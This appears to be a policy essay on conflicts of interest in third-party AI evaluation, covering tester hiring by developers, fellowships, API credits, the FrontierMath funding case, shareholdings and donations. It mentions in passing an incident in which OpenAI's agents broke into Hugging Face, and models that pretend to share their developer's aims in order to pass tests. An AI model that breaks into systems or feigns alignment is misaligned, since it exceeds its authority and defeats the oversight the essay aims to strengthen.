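Yeon-Koo Che argued in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995) that letting officials move to jobs in the industry they monitor can improve inspection. In his theory, an official decides how much effort to put into learning a firm's business, knowing that the industry may later hire her and pay for that knowledge. If the knowledge also makes her a better inspector, the public benefits while she is still in office. If the industry would rather pay for her contacts in the agency, she will work on building contacts instead.

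Che also found that a government may do better to tolerate some collusion than to eliminate it. An official on a flat salary has no reason to search hard for evidence, but she has one if she can sell her silence about what she finds. Some of these deals fail, and the public then receives evidence that nobody would otherwise have found.

Another invented example shows how tolerating some deals can improve inspection. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability. Searching for it takes effort that the tester values at 4 and succeeds half the time, and the developer would give her a job worth 20 for her silence. If a perfect ban stops every deal and she earns a flat fee, she has no reason to search, so the public learns nothing. If the ban stops only half the deals, searching brings her 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 5 on average, which is more than the effort, so she searches. The public then learns of the danger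 in a quarter of cases, when she finds it and the ban stops the deal.

A regulator with money can improve on this. With the leaky ban, it could match the job by paying 20 for each adverse finding, an average of 10 per test, and the public would hear of the danger in half of cases. The extra cost is worthwhile if knowing about the danger is worth more than 40. With a perfect ban, a reward just above 8 would make her search. Tolerance looks best where a missed problem does little damage or the regulator has no budget for rewards. In testing for the ability to help make a pathogen, a missed problem could do great damage.

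David Salant argues in *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995) that a regulator's hope of a later job with a company can encourage useful investment. Suppose an electricity company is considering a power station that costs 100 to build and 20 to run, and is worth 200 to customers. Once the station is built, a regulator who cares only about customers will set a price that covers only the running cost. The company foresees this and doesn't build, so customers get nothing. A regulator who hopes to work for the company would allow a price of 130, so the company would build the station and earn 10, and customers would gain 70.

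A developer's openness is the closest equivalent in AI testing to a utility's investment in a power station, because a developer that lets testers read its internal data for eleven weeks cannot make them forget what they learned. Testers who might want to work there later will be discreet, so the developer may show them more. But a tester can sign a confidentiality agreement, whereas the utility regulator in Salant's model cannot bind herself to a future price. Anthropic already had a right to redact METR's report. Since contracts can protect a developer's secrets, the public does not need to accept lenient testing in return for openness.

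### Analysts, examiners and lawyers who changed sides

Researchers have tested both beliefs in fields with many inspectors. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the credit rating industry, because several agencies rate the same borrower and researchers can check one agency's ratings against another's.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. They measured how the gap between the analyst's agency's ratings and other agencies' ratings changed before the analyst left, since an improvement in a company's finances should have raised both. The departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of the other companies they covered, which makes it unlikely that they had simply grown more optimistic. The study cannot rule out that some analysts sincerely admired the company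 they joined, and both rated it highly and applied for a job there for that reason, but investors received the inflated rating either way.

Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) reached a more favourable view. It studied analysts at the rating agency Moody's who graded securities built from bundles of loans, and compared those who later joined investment banks with colleagues grading similar securities at the same time. The banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. Those analysts were no more accurate than their colleagues on securities that their future employer had brought to market, but these securities were a small part of their work.

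Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and the law firms that file applications often hire them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann examined more than a million decisions at the US patent office. Examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms where the examiners might plausibly have looked for work, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Later inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners let weaker applications through.

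A secret deal would not explain the extra leniency towards firms that never hired the examiner, because it would have benefited only the firm that made it. An examiner who goes easy on several possible employers is probably hoping for a job from one of them, so a regulator that searched for promises would have found nothing.

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission seem to have behaved differently. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 of the Commission's lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the Commission recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the case named the chief executive. Over the whole sample, the results fit the idea that lawyers who hope to move to private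 practice work harder to show their skill, but there was some sign of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A Commission lawyer sues one company and then joins a law firm that defends many others. The firm wants a lawyer whom the other side respects, and doesn't hold the earlier suit against her. The rating analysts were accurate across the market as a whole but lenient toward the one employer they were about to join. AI testers are more like analysts rating a future employer, because the developer whose model they examine is often the one they might join. There are also only about seven such developers, so testers have little of the wider market in which Kempf's analysts earned their reputation for accuracy.

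Developers have reason to hire strict testers, since their own safety teams need people who can find flaws in models. But unlike a lawyer in court, a tester can show this skill in private. She can impress the developer's staff by explaining a flaw in a meeting, then describe it gently in the published report. A regulator could make testers' skill more visible by requiring developers to publish each tester's findings under the tester's name once the flaw is fixed, so that other employers can see who found what.

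### Moves in both directions

The clearest AI case is the METR team member who discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment in autumn 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the person declined an offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. Bak-Coleman cites the talks as an example of a conflict that AEF-1's question about employment misses, but mentions neither the refusal nor the review.

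Both facts count in METR's favour, as does the disclosure, but the review had limits. METR's main result was that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It is harder for a colleague to notice that someone favoured one reasonable interpretation over another than to find a mistake in a calculation.

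It is unclear whether Anthropic would have preferred a high or a low estimate. The company filed to sell shares to the public three days before METR's staff finished their work there. Investors would have taken a high estimate as a sign that its technology was advancing quickly, and governments as a sign that it might be getting dangerous. A regulator checking the report for a favour would therefore not know whether to look for an estimate that was too high or too low.

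Moves from developers to testers are at least as common. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee left for METR in 2026. Tom Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR and then contributed to its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives another example, Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI who now runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight. Consultants move too. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the safety document for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce study of how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. The subjects differ, so Hewitt was not evaluating his own work, but a reader would want to know about his earlier role.

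A tester who used to work for a developer may be loyal to old colleagues, may want to keep open the option of going back, or may instead bear a grudge, but the past job is not a reward for anything in the later report. Former employees also bring skill. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, for example because a model pretends to share its developer's aims, and many of the people who know most about this have worked for a developer. AI companies told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit.

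Staff also move between AI developers and government testing bodies. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, some months after the institute had tested one of Anthropic's models. Nothing on the public record connects her move with what the institute reported. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, later led safety work at the US institute, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in 2026.

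Christiano's appointment to the board of OpenAI's foundation drew criticism because he is married to one of the lead outside investigators of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that she was investigating OpenAI while her husband was on the board. The dates can't establish whether either of them expected the appointment during the investigation, though there is no evidence that they did. Any rule that looks only at dates will leave the same doubt about people who have done nothing wrong.

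### Waiting periods

The obvious remedy is to make testers wait before they join a company they have examined. Even a short wait can help, because the prospect of a job is worth less the further off the job is. If only half of informal offers would survive a year's delay, the value of the two-point gap in the earlier example falls from $24,000 to $12,000.

Testing organisations in California cannot impose the delay by contract, because state law voids agreements that stop people from practising their profession after they leave an employer. In 2008 the California Supreme Court struck down a clause that barred a departing tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from working for his former clients for eighteen months. A testing organisation would want a similar clause. California law matters here because METR is in Berkeley, and Anthropic and OpenAI are in San Francisco.

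A developer's private promise not to hire a tester's staff is also legally risky. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple, Adobe and other technology companies over agreements not to recruit one another's employees. A legislature could still impose a waiting period by statute, since the California rule governs contracts and a legislature can make exceptions to its own laws.

The harder objection to a waiting period is that it could worsen the shortage of testers. Someone who expects to test for two years and then join a developer may not take the testing job. In the earlier example, a tester with a 10% chance of a job that pays $300,000 more would lose $30,000 on average by waiting a year, and would want roughly that much in extra pay, which the regulator or a donor would have to provide. A waiting period is much less of a burden for people who move from a developer to a tester,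 because a former OpenAI employee at METR can spend the year assessing Anthropic, Google or Meta.

### Section 206

American auditing law instead places the burden on the accounting firm. Enron, the energy company whose false accounts came to light in 2001, had a chief accounting officer who had previously worked for its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Congress responded with section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked for that firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began.

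The rule does not conflict with California's law, because the accountant remains free to take the job. If the accountant takes it, the company has to find another auditor, at some cost and in view of its investors. The accounting firm loses the company's business, which gives it a reason to watch staff who seem too friendly with a client. A regulator can easily collect the evidence, which is only a list of who worked on the audit and the date of the hire.

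Copying section 206 directly would not work well for AI testing, for two reasons. The section covers only a few senior posts, while developers mostly hire testers as researchers, so a useful version would have to cover ordinary jobs. A developer could then use the rule against a tester it disliked. After a harsh report, it could hire one junior member of the tester's team, and the law would bar the tester from testing for that company for a year. A listed company that loses its auditor must still be audited, but an American AI developer lets testers in voluntarily and might be glad to see one leave.

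A rule could stop developers from using hiring to punish testers if it left the tester in place and put the burden on the developer. For instance, a developer that hired a member of a test team within a year could have to accept an additional tester chosen by an outside body, and pay for it through that body. The developer could still hire an exceptional researcher who was worth the trouble, but it would gain nothing by hiring someone merely to punish or reward a report.

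### Checking the report after the hire

AI testing could adopt, with little change, a rule for credit rating agencies in the United States. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, when an analyst leaves an agency for a company whose rating they worked on in the previous year, the agency must check whether the conflict of interest influenced the rating and correct it if so.

A regulator could require a review whenever an AI developer hires someone who tested its models in the past year. A person from another organisation would compare the published report with the test logs and ask which tests the departing tester had dropped and why. The regulator can prove that the hire happened, and the review would let it look for omitted evidence, which it can sometimes prove too. This would raise the expected penalty for hiding a finding without stopping anyone from changing jobs.

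The review depends on the logs, so a developer that holds an embedded tester's records would have to preserve them for at least the look-back period, and an outside reviewer would need permission to read them. The review would do little to test a judgement like METR's estimate of the pace of research, because the reviewer would face the same ambiguous evidence as the original team.

### Job talks during a test

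Job talks that begin during a test are easier to regulate because they leave emails, interview calendars and offer letters. A flat ban on a developer recruiting members of a current test team would meet the conditions for a ban, since a regulator can prove the approach and the test does not need it. The ban should fall more heavily on the developer, which has lawyers and a recruiting department, than on the individual tester, who may only have answered a message.

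Some testers will still start job talks with developers themselves, and they should step aside from work on those developers when they do. US federal officials already follow a similar rule. An official who applies to a company, or does not turn down an approach from one, must stop working on matters that affect it. If an unsolicited application gets no reply, the restriction ends after two months. An official who refuses an approach at once can carry on. This exception matters in AI testing, because without it a developer could remove a troublesome assessor by sending her a job offer.

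Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer. A pending job offer is arguably such an interest, although Apollo's published norms do not mention job talks. In the Anthropic case, METR had a colleague review the conflicted person's work. This is understandable, because losing one full-time member would have cut the team's capacity by about 40%. But a reviewer sees only the work that was done, and would miss a line of questioning that the person decided against because it might annoy a future employer. Large testers can remove the person without losing much capacity, and small ones could ask a colleague to choose the questions as well as check the answers.

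Disclosure should cover the job talks, their dates and outcome, and what the person worked on, but need not name the person. It should also cover past years. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, which would have covered much of the recent movement between developers and testers. Comparing developers' lists with testers' lists should work better for job talks than for other benefits, because a candidate who turned the developer down has no reason to hide the talks.

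Disclosure cannot reveal a tester's hope of a job at a developer if the tester has discussed it with nobody. A funder can weaken that incentive by narrowing the pay gap between testing and building models. In the earlier example, raising the tester's salary from $200,000 to $300,000 cuts the extra value of the developer job from $1.2 million to $800,000, and the value to the tester of writing the mild report from $24,000 to $16,000. The raise would cost $4 million a year for forty staff, and would also make it easier to recruit testers who do not want to leave.

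## Research grants, API credits and computing time

AI developers supply a good deal of the money and computing power that outside safety researchers need. Some of this support goes to people who will never test a model, but the part that should concern a regulator goes to organisations that examine the donor's own models.

### What developers give and who chooses

The smallest gifts are credits, which are prepaid allowances for sending requests to a model through its API, the interface that other software uses. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 of credits for work on subjects such as alignment and misuse. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and the credits expire after a year. Under a newer and much larger scheme, the company is giving 100,000 researchers free use of its most advanced models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000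 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) describes the scheme as part of a $250 million initiative to support science. Anthropic also gives credits to scientists. Under the programme's official rules, last updated in August 2026, it picks the recipients "in its sole discretion".

Fellowships are worth much more to each person. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) gives Anthropic's terms as $3,850 a week and about $15,000 of computing a month for four months. *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* (Particle.news) lists the same rates for OpenAI's programme, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. An OpenAI fellow receives about $81,000 in pay and about $70,000 of computing over those 21 weeks. OpenAI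 staff mentor the fellows, and each fellow must produce a paper, benchmark or dataset.

A fellowship can also serve as a trial for a job. More than 40% of Anthropic's first group of fellows joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial guide from Learn Anthropic. A waiting period that barred testers from jobs at a developer but not from its fellowships would therefore be easy to get round.

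Developers also fund testers jointly. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charities. The Forum is an industry body founded by those four companies. It has managed the fund directly since June 2025, when the Meridian Institute, the outside organisation that had run it, announced its own closure. In December 2025 the fund gave over $5 million to 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the testers Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty among the recipients.

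Companies have also given to the Alignment Project, a government programme through which Britain's AI Security Institute pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a gift of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the programme's £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business contribute too. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications, and that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the shortlist of 101.

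OpenAI says its money does not influence which grants are awarded. If so, a researcher with one of these grants owes OpenAI very little. The Institute is more exposed to OpenAI's influence, because it tests AI models and OpenAI will decide whether to fund the Institute's programme again.

### Tokens for the test and tokens for the tester

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts to get a model to break into a computer network, each using $50 worth of tokens, and the developer supplies the $50,000 of tokens free. These credits are an input to the test, which uses them up and leaves the tester no richer. If the developer also gives the tester $50,000 of tokens for the tester's own research project, those credits are a payment in kind, because the tester would otherwise have had to buy them or drop the project.

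API credits for testing a developer's model and API credits for the tester's other work look identical in the developer's billing system. A regulator can tell them apart by asking whether the tester would have needed the credits if it had never agreed to test this developer. If so, they are a payment. Some cases remain unclear, such as credits for research on better testing methods, which helps the tester's reputation and also improves its next test.

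METR uses free tokens from AI companies for "evaluations, research, and engineering", so they support both its testing and its other work. Such allowances can be large. In March 2026 an attacker stole one of METR's keys to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR (2026) says it was slow to notice because it was used to running huge numbers of requests, was not paying for the tokens, and could not set a spending limit on the key.

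METR has since added spending alerts where it can. A regulator would want a simpler arrangement in which each test has a separate account with a fixed allowance and a stated purpose. For security reasons, METR already keeps its keys to public models apart from its keys to unreleased ones, so dividing accounts by purpose should not be hard. Separating public from unreleased models also matters because anyone can buy tokens for a public model but not for an unreleased one.

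### What a free token costs

Developers charge more for tokens than they cost to produce. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on electricity and chips to produce them. A gift of 60 billion tokens has a list price of $600,000 and costs the developer $240,000. Its value to the tester depends on how many of those tokens the tester would otherwise have bought.

| Case | Cost to the developer | Worth to the tester | Cost per dollar of benefit |
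|---|---|---|---|
| The tester would have bought all the tokens | $240,000 | $600,000 | $0.40 |
| The tester would have bought half, and values the rest at a tenth of the price | $240,000 | $330,000 | $0.73 |
| The developer has idle chips and spends only $1 per million tokens | $60,000 | $600,000 | $0.10 |
| The developer has to turn away paying customers to serve the tester | $600,000 | $600,000 | $1.00 |

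Cash costs a developer at least a dollar for each dollar that reaches the tester, so credits are a cheaper way to provide the same value in three of these cases and cost the same in the fourth. Credits lose this advantage once the tester has more than it can use, which limits how much a developer can usefully give in credits.

A regulator could prove the exact size of a gift of API credits, because the developer's systems count every token. Proving why the developer chose that amount is no easier than proving why a tester lost a contract. If the next year's allowance falls from 60 billion tokens to 30 billion after a harsh report, the developer may be punishing the tester or may be short of chips. A regulator could also mistake a price cut for punishment. If the developer halved its prices and kept the allowance at 60 billion tokens, the value of the gift would fall from $600,000 to $300,000,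 although the tester could do just as much with it. Records should therefore include both the number of tokens and their price.

### How three testers handle it

METR accepts free tokens from developers but not money. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since a tester that does not have to buy tokens can spend the money on something else. METR could probably pay for much of its own research, because the $600,000 that the thief used is less than 1% of what its donors have recently committed.

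Transluce's policy lets it accept computing credits that reduce the cost of an evaluation or related research, and Transluce promises to disclose them in the publications that used them. But credits for one research project could still affect a later evaluation without being disclosed there. Transluce promises to state in its evaluations whether it has had funding from the developer, but it defines funding as monetary donations or revenue, so the promise doesn't expressly cover those earlier credits. The policy also does not require Transluce to publish the amount of credits it receives.

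Apollo Research has the strictest rule on paper, since it refuses grants from organisations it evaluates. It published this rule two weeks before the AI Safety Fund announced a grant to Apollo for building monitors that detect scheming. The grant may be consistent with the rule, since the Forum has no models for Apollo to evaluate and charities paid for part of the fund. But OpenAI, whose models Apollo evaluates, also backs the fund. A regulator that bans grants has to specify whether the ban covers money that passes through a developers' association. Otherwise, developers will be able to give through the association what they could not give directly.

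### FrontierMath

The best-documented case of undisclosed developer money in AI testing concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark announced in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Its problems were new and very hard, and Epoch kept them unpublished so that developers could not train their models on the answers. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model and said it had solved about 25%. The same day Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support.

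Most readers learned what the support amounted to in January 2025, from a LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems, but needed OpenAI's written consent to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 launch.

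More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark. Epoch had told some of them that an unnamed AI company was paying, and had told others nothing about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with them. He said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. One reader told him to get it in writing, but one of the mathematicians answered that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it would be hard to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

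*'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who thought OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to make its progress look greater than it was. No one has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The public version of o3 later scored about 10% in Epoch's test. Epoch offered innocent explanations for the gap, such as more computing power in OpenAI's run and a different selection of problems. Epoch published the lower score, which suggests that the money had not made it lenient.

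The case still did damage, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark used to test its model and could read most of the answers, and nobody outside could tell. The contract would have proved the payment in any court, but it also let OpenAI control when Epoch could mention it. One reader of the LessWrong post estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the work cost between $400,000 and $2 million, a small sum for OpenAI. A regulator could prevent a repeat by making any clause that hides a developer's funding of a tester or benchmark unenforceable.

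In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to disclose industry funding and data access to the public, and to contributors before they start work. In June, its *What is Epoch?* (2025) conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models", and committed Epoch to owning its future benchmarks and giving all companies equal access to them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for a later collection of unsolved problems follows this rule by offering the programs that check solutions to any company for a fee, without giving any of them exclusive access.

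*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* presents the version of the benchmark that Epoch AI released in June 2026, after correcting errors in 42% of the problems. It still includes a notice that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI also remains a client of Epoch, whose *Funders* lists two OpenAI contracts for 2026, one of them an audit of the FrontierMath data, alongside work for Google DeepMind. Readers can now take those contracts into account when Epoch reports OpenAI's scores.

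### What medicine found

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship for decades because drug companies fund many trials of their own drugs. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which combines the results of medical studies. They drew on 75 papers that compared trials funded by manufacturers with other trials. The manufacturers' trials reported favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often.

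Lundh and colleagues also compared the usual signs of quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments randomly. The manufacturers' trials did about as well as the others on these, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reviewer who checked the trials one at a time would therefore have missed the difference. The difference could come from choices that such checks do not cover, such as testing a new drug against a weak dose of its rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of it may be innocent, since companies are likely to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

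The lesson from drug trials applies more to FrontierMath and paid tests than to research grants. A drug company usually has a say in the design of a trial it pays for, but a developer doesn't gain a say in a tester's tests by giving it credits for unrelated research. The tester could still choose easy tests to please the developer, and checking the tester's published results would not reveal this.

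Governments have also made payments to doctors public. The American Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug and device companies to report what they give doctors, including meals, and the federal government has published the figures online since 2014. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda found that when Massachusetts began to require disclosure in 2009, doctors there wrote fewer prescriptions in all three drug classes studied, compared with doctors just across the state border. The same researchers found that the national register reduced payments by only about 2% on average, and by less for the doctors who had received the most.

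Few patients seem to have used the register. In a national survey by Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues, about 65% of the patients had recently seen a doctor who took industry payments, but only 5% knew whether their own doctor did. Researchers made better use of the register. In 2016, Colette DeJong and colleagues linked the records of some 280,000 doctors to their prescriptions. They found that doctors who had received even one meal connected with a drug, typically worth less than $20, prescribed that drug more often. They could not show that the meals caused the extra prescriptions, since companies may prefer to buy meals for doctors who already like their products.

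A register of developers' gifts to testers would cover too few testers to support statistics of that kind. It would still be cheap to run, and specialists, journalists and rival testers would probably read it more closely than patients read about their doctors. It would have exposed OpenAI's payment to Epoch months before the o3 launch. The Massachusetts result suggests that people may change their behaviour when they know others can look, even if few others do.

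### Would the research happen without developers?

The main objection to restricting these gifts is that much safety research depends on them. The Alignment Project turned down more than 90% of its applicants even with the companies' money. OpenAI's gift alone pays for eleven projects at £500,000 each. A doctoral student with no grant may be able to study a frontier model only because a developer gave her $1,000 of credits. Stopping her to protect independence would be perverse, because her work does not require it.

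But a ban need not affect her. It can cover only gifts from a developer to organisations that test that developer's models, from the time they agree to a test until a year after the report. Few organisations fall into that group, and the best known can raise money elsewhere. Epoch's funders page lists a gift of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. In July the same donor gave Epoch $600,000 for computing, as much as the thief used from METR's free allowance. The ban would be harder on smaller testers. A specialist biosecurity team, for instance, may have no large donor and may need a grant to build the benchmark for its next test. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* credits the AI Safety Fund with supporting SecureBio's test of whether models can help with laboratory work on viruses, which is the kind of tool that regulators need.

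Those teams could still receive developers' money through a fund in which the developers neither choose the recipients nor see the applications. The Alignment Project comes close to this. The AI Safety Fund was closer to it when the Meridian Institute ran the fund than it is now, under the companies' own association. Developers should also commit their contributions for several years, because a fund that must ask them for money every year has its own reason to avoid offending them.

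The rule would let developers give testers the tokens that a test uses up, in an amount fixed before the test begins, and forbid free tokens for anything else. Testers or their donors would have to buy any other tokens they need. At list price, donors would pay $600,000 for tokens that cost the developer $240,000 to produce, so the developer would profit from a rule meant to restrain it. A regulator could avoid this by requiring developers to sell research tokens to all approved testers at cost and on the same terms.

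## Shares held by testers, their families and their donors

A developer can stop giving a tester free tokens after a harsh report, but shares put pressure on her without the developer doing anything. If she owns shares and her report lowers the company's value, she loses money as soon as investors react, even if nobody at the company knows she owns them. The developer grants her nothing in return for the report, so there is no side contract, and a regulator that searched for a promise or a threat would find neither.

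The honesty condition needs one more term to cover shares. Let *h* be the amount that the tester's shares lose if an adverse finding comes out. She gains by hiding the finding when *kD* + *h* is more than *s* + *f*. Even if the developer cannot pay her, so that *k* is zero, she gains by hiding it if *h* is more than *s* + *f*. Making side deals more expensive does not change *h*.

Shares are easier to regulate than most benefits. While a developer is private, its share register lists the shareholders. After it goes public, brokers hold most of the shares for clients, so a regulator has to ask testers for declarations and check them against brokerage statements. Nobody needs shares to test a model, so the regulator can order a tester to sell them or stay out of the test.

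### Who loses when a developer's value falls

Fortune (2026) gave Anthropic's value as $965 billion in June. The table assumes that an adverse finding takes 2% off that figure. The holdings are invented, except that Forbes has estimated each co-founder's share of Anthropic at about 1.8%, a figure that appears in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

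| Who has the interest | Holding | Loss from a 2% fall |
|---|---|---|
| A tester | $500,000 of Anthropic shares | $10,000 |
| A tester | $500,000 in a broad fund with 1% of its money in Anthropic | $100 |
| A tester's wife, who works at Anthropic | $5 million of shares | $100,000 |
| A tester's brother, who co-founded Anthropic | 1.8% of the company | About $350 million |
| A testing nonprofit with an income of $10 million | No shares, but 32% of its income comes from Anthropic employees, whose gifts shrink in step with their wealth | $64,000 a year |

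The tester's own $10,000 is less than the $24,000 that the hope of a job was worth in the earlier example. A ban on direct holdings is still worthwhile because it imposes so little burden. It should exempt diversified funds, as Transluce's definition of direct equity does, since almost everyone with a pension owns some technology shares that way. US federal officials may also work on a matter involving a listed company while holding up to $15,000 of its shares. In the table's example, a holding of that size would lose $300.

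The ban should also cover bets against a developer, because a tester who has sold borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, gains from a harsh report. It should cover shares that a tester has recently given away, too. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation to test it. A regulator could treat shares as still belonging to the tester for a year or two after the gift.

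Testers cannot always sell their shares easily. Anthropic first let current and former employees sell shares in February 2026, through an offer worth up to $6 billion. A former employee who had joined a testing organisation the year before would have had to keep her shares until then, and should not have worked on any test of Anthropic while she held them. Selling may also bring a large tax bill. The US government lets officials postpone that tax if it has required them to sell and they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Congress could offer testers the same relief.

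### Spouses, siblings and friends

Couples usually share their money, so a wife's shares in the developer affect a tester almost as much as his own. A regulator cannot reasonably order her to sell, because she has not agreed to test anything. If she works for the developer, she may also receive new shares every year as part of her pay. The tester can stay off the test instead. Transluce requires this when one of its staff, or that person's spouse, partner or dependant, has a "significant financial interest" in the developer. The rule would be easier to enforce if it stated an amount.

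A tester may not know what shares a sibling owns, and the sibling has no duty to disclose them. American auditing rules count a sibling's shares in a client only if they exceed 5% of the company, though a separate rule covers relatives who run a client's finances. At Anthropic's June valuation, 5% is about $48 billion, so the co-founder in the table, who owns $17 billion of shares, falls well below the limit. A percentage limit written for ordinary companies would apply to hardly anyone at a frontier developer.

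A more practical rule would require each tester to declare any parent, sibling or adult child who works for the developer or who, to her knowledge, owns a large stake in it. The rule would miss stakes she does not know about, but those cannot affect her report. The regulator could punish a false declaration only if it could show that she knew it was false, perhaps from messages or family trust documents.

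Rules with fixed categories do not work for friends, because no record shows who a person's friends are. Bak-Coleman quotes the test METR applies to its own staff, which is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. A regulator could require testers to apply that test and record the answer, but it could not easily prove an answer wrong.

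### Gifts from developers' employees

A testing organisation can avoid owning shares in developers, as Transluce does. It still needs a rule for gifts, because American donors often give shares rather than cash to avoid tax on the gain. Donated shares in a developer give the organisation a stake in that developer until it sells them, so it should sell them on the day they arrive and refuse any it cannot sell.

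Many donors sell their shares and donate the cash. Transluce received 6% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These donations had no conditions, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves.

That 32% is more than twice the 15% of fee income at which the European audit rules treat dependence on one client as a threat. The comparison is a little unfair to Transluce, because an audit client can withdraw its whole fee with one decision, whereas a group of employees would have to stop giving one by one. If fifty people gave equal amounts, losing any one of them would cost less than 1% of revenue, but a single donor who gave it all would have as much power as a large client. Transluce publishes the total for each company's employees but not the amount from the largest donor, and a regulator should ask for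 both.

Employees of one company also hear the same news and talk to one another. In the table, the nonprofit loses only $64,000 when its donors become 2% poorer. If a fifth of them stopped giving because a report annoyed them, it would lose $640,000, even if the developer asked no one to stop. But many people who work at Anthropic worry about AI, and some may give to a tester because they want it to be tough on their employer. No public evidence shows which reaction is more common.

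Transluce counts only donors who were employees when they gave. A donor who left Anthropic last month and still has $50 million in its shares would not be included in the 32%, although she has more to lose from a bad report than most current staff. Transluce should count donors by the shares they own as well as by where they work.

METR seems to have tightened its rule on gifts from developers' employees during 2026. In March it told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually much stricter. METR now refuses gifts from any employee of a frontier developer and any gift made at an employee's direction. The rule on directed gifts matters because many rich Americans give through donor-advised funds, in which a charity legally owns the money and the donor suggests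 where to send it.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, runs pooled funds that support METR. Transformer expects Longview to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving, so some of that money may still reach METR unless Longview keeps it separate. The danger is small, because the fund manager chooses who receives grants and no single employee can threaten to withdraw METR's grant. A regulator could reasonably allow this route and ban direct gifts above a modest size.

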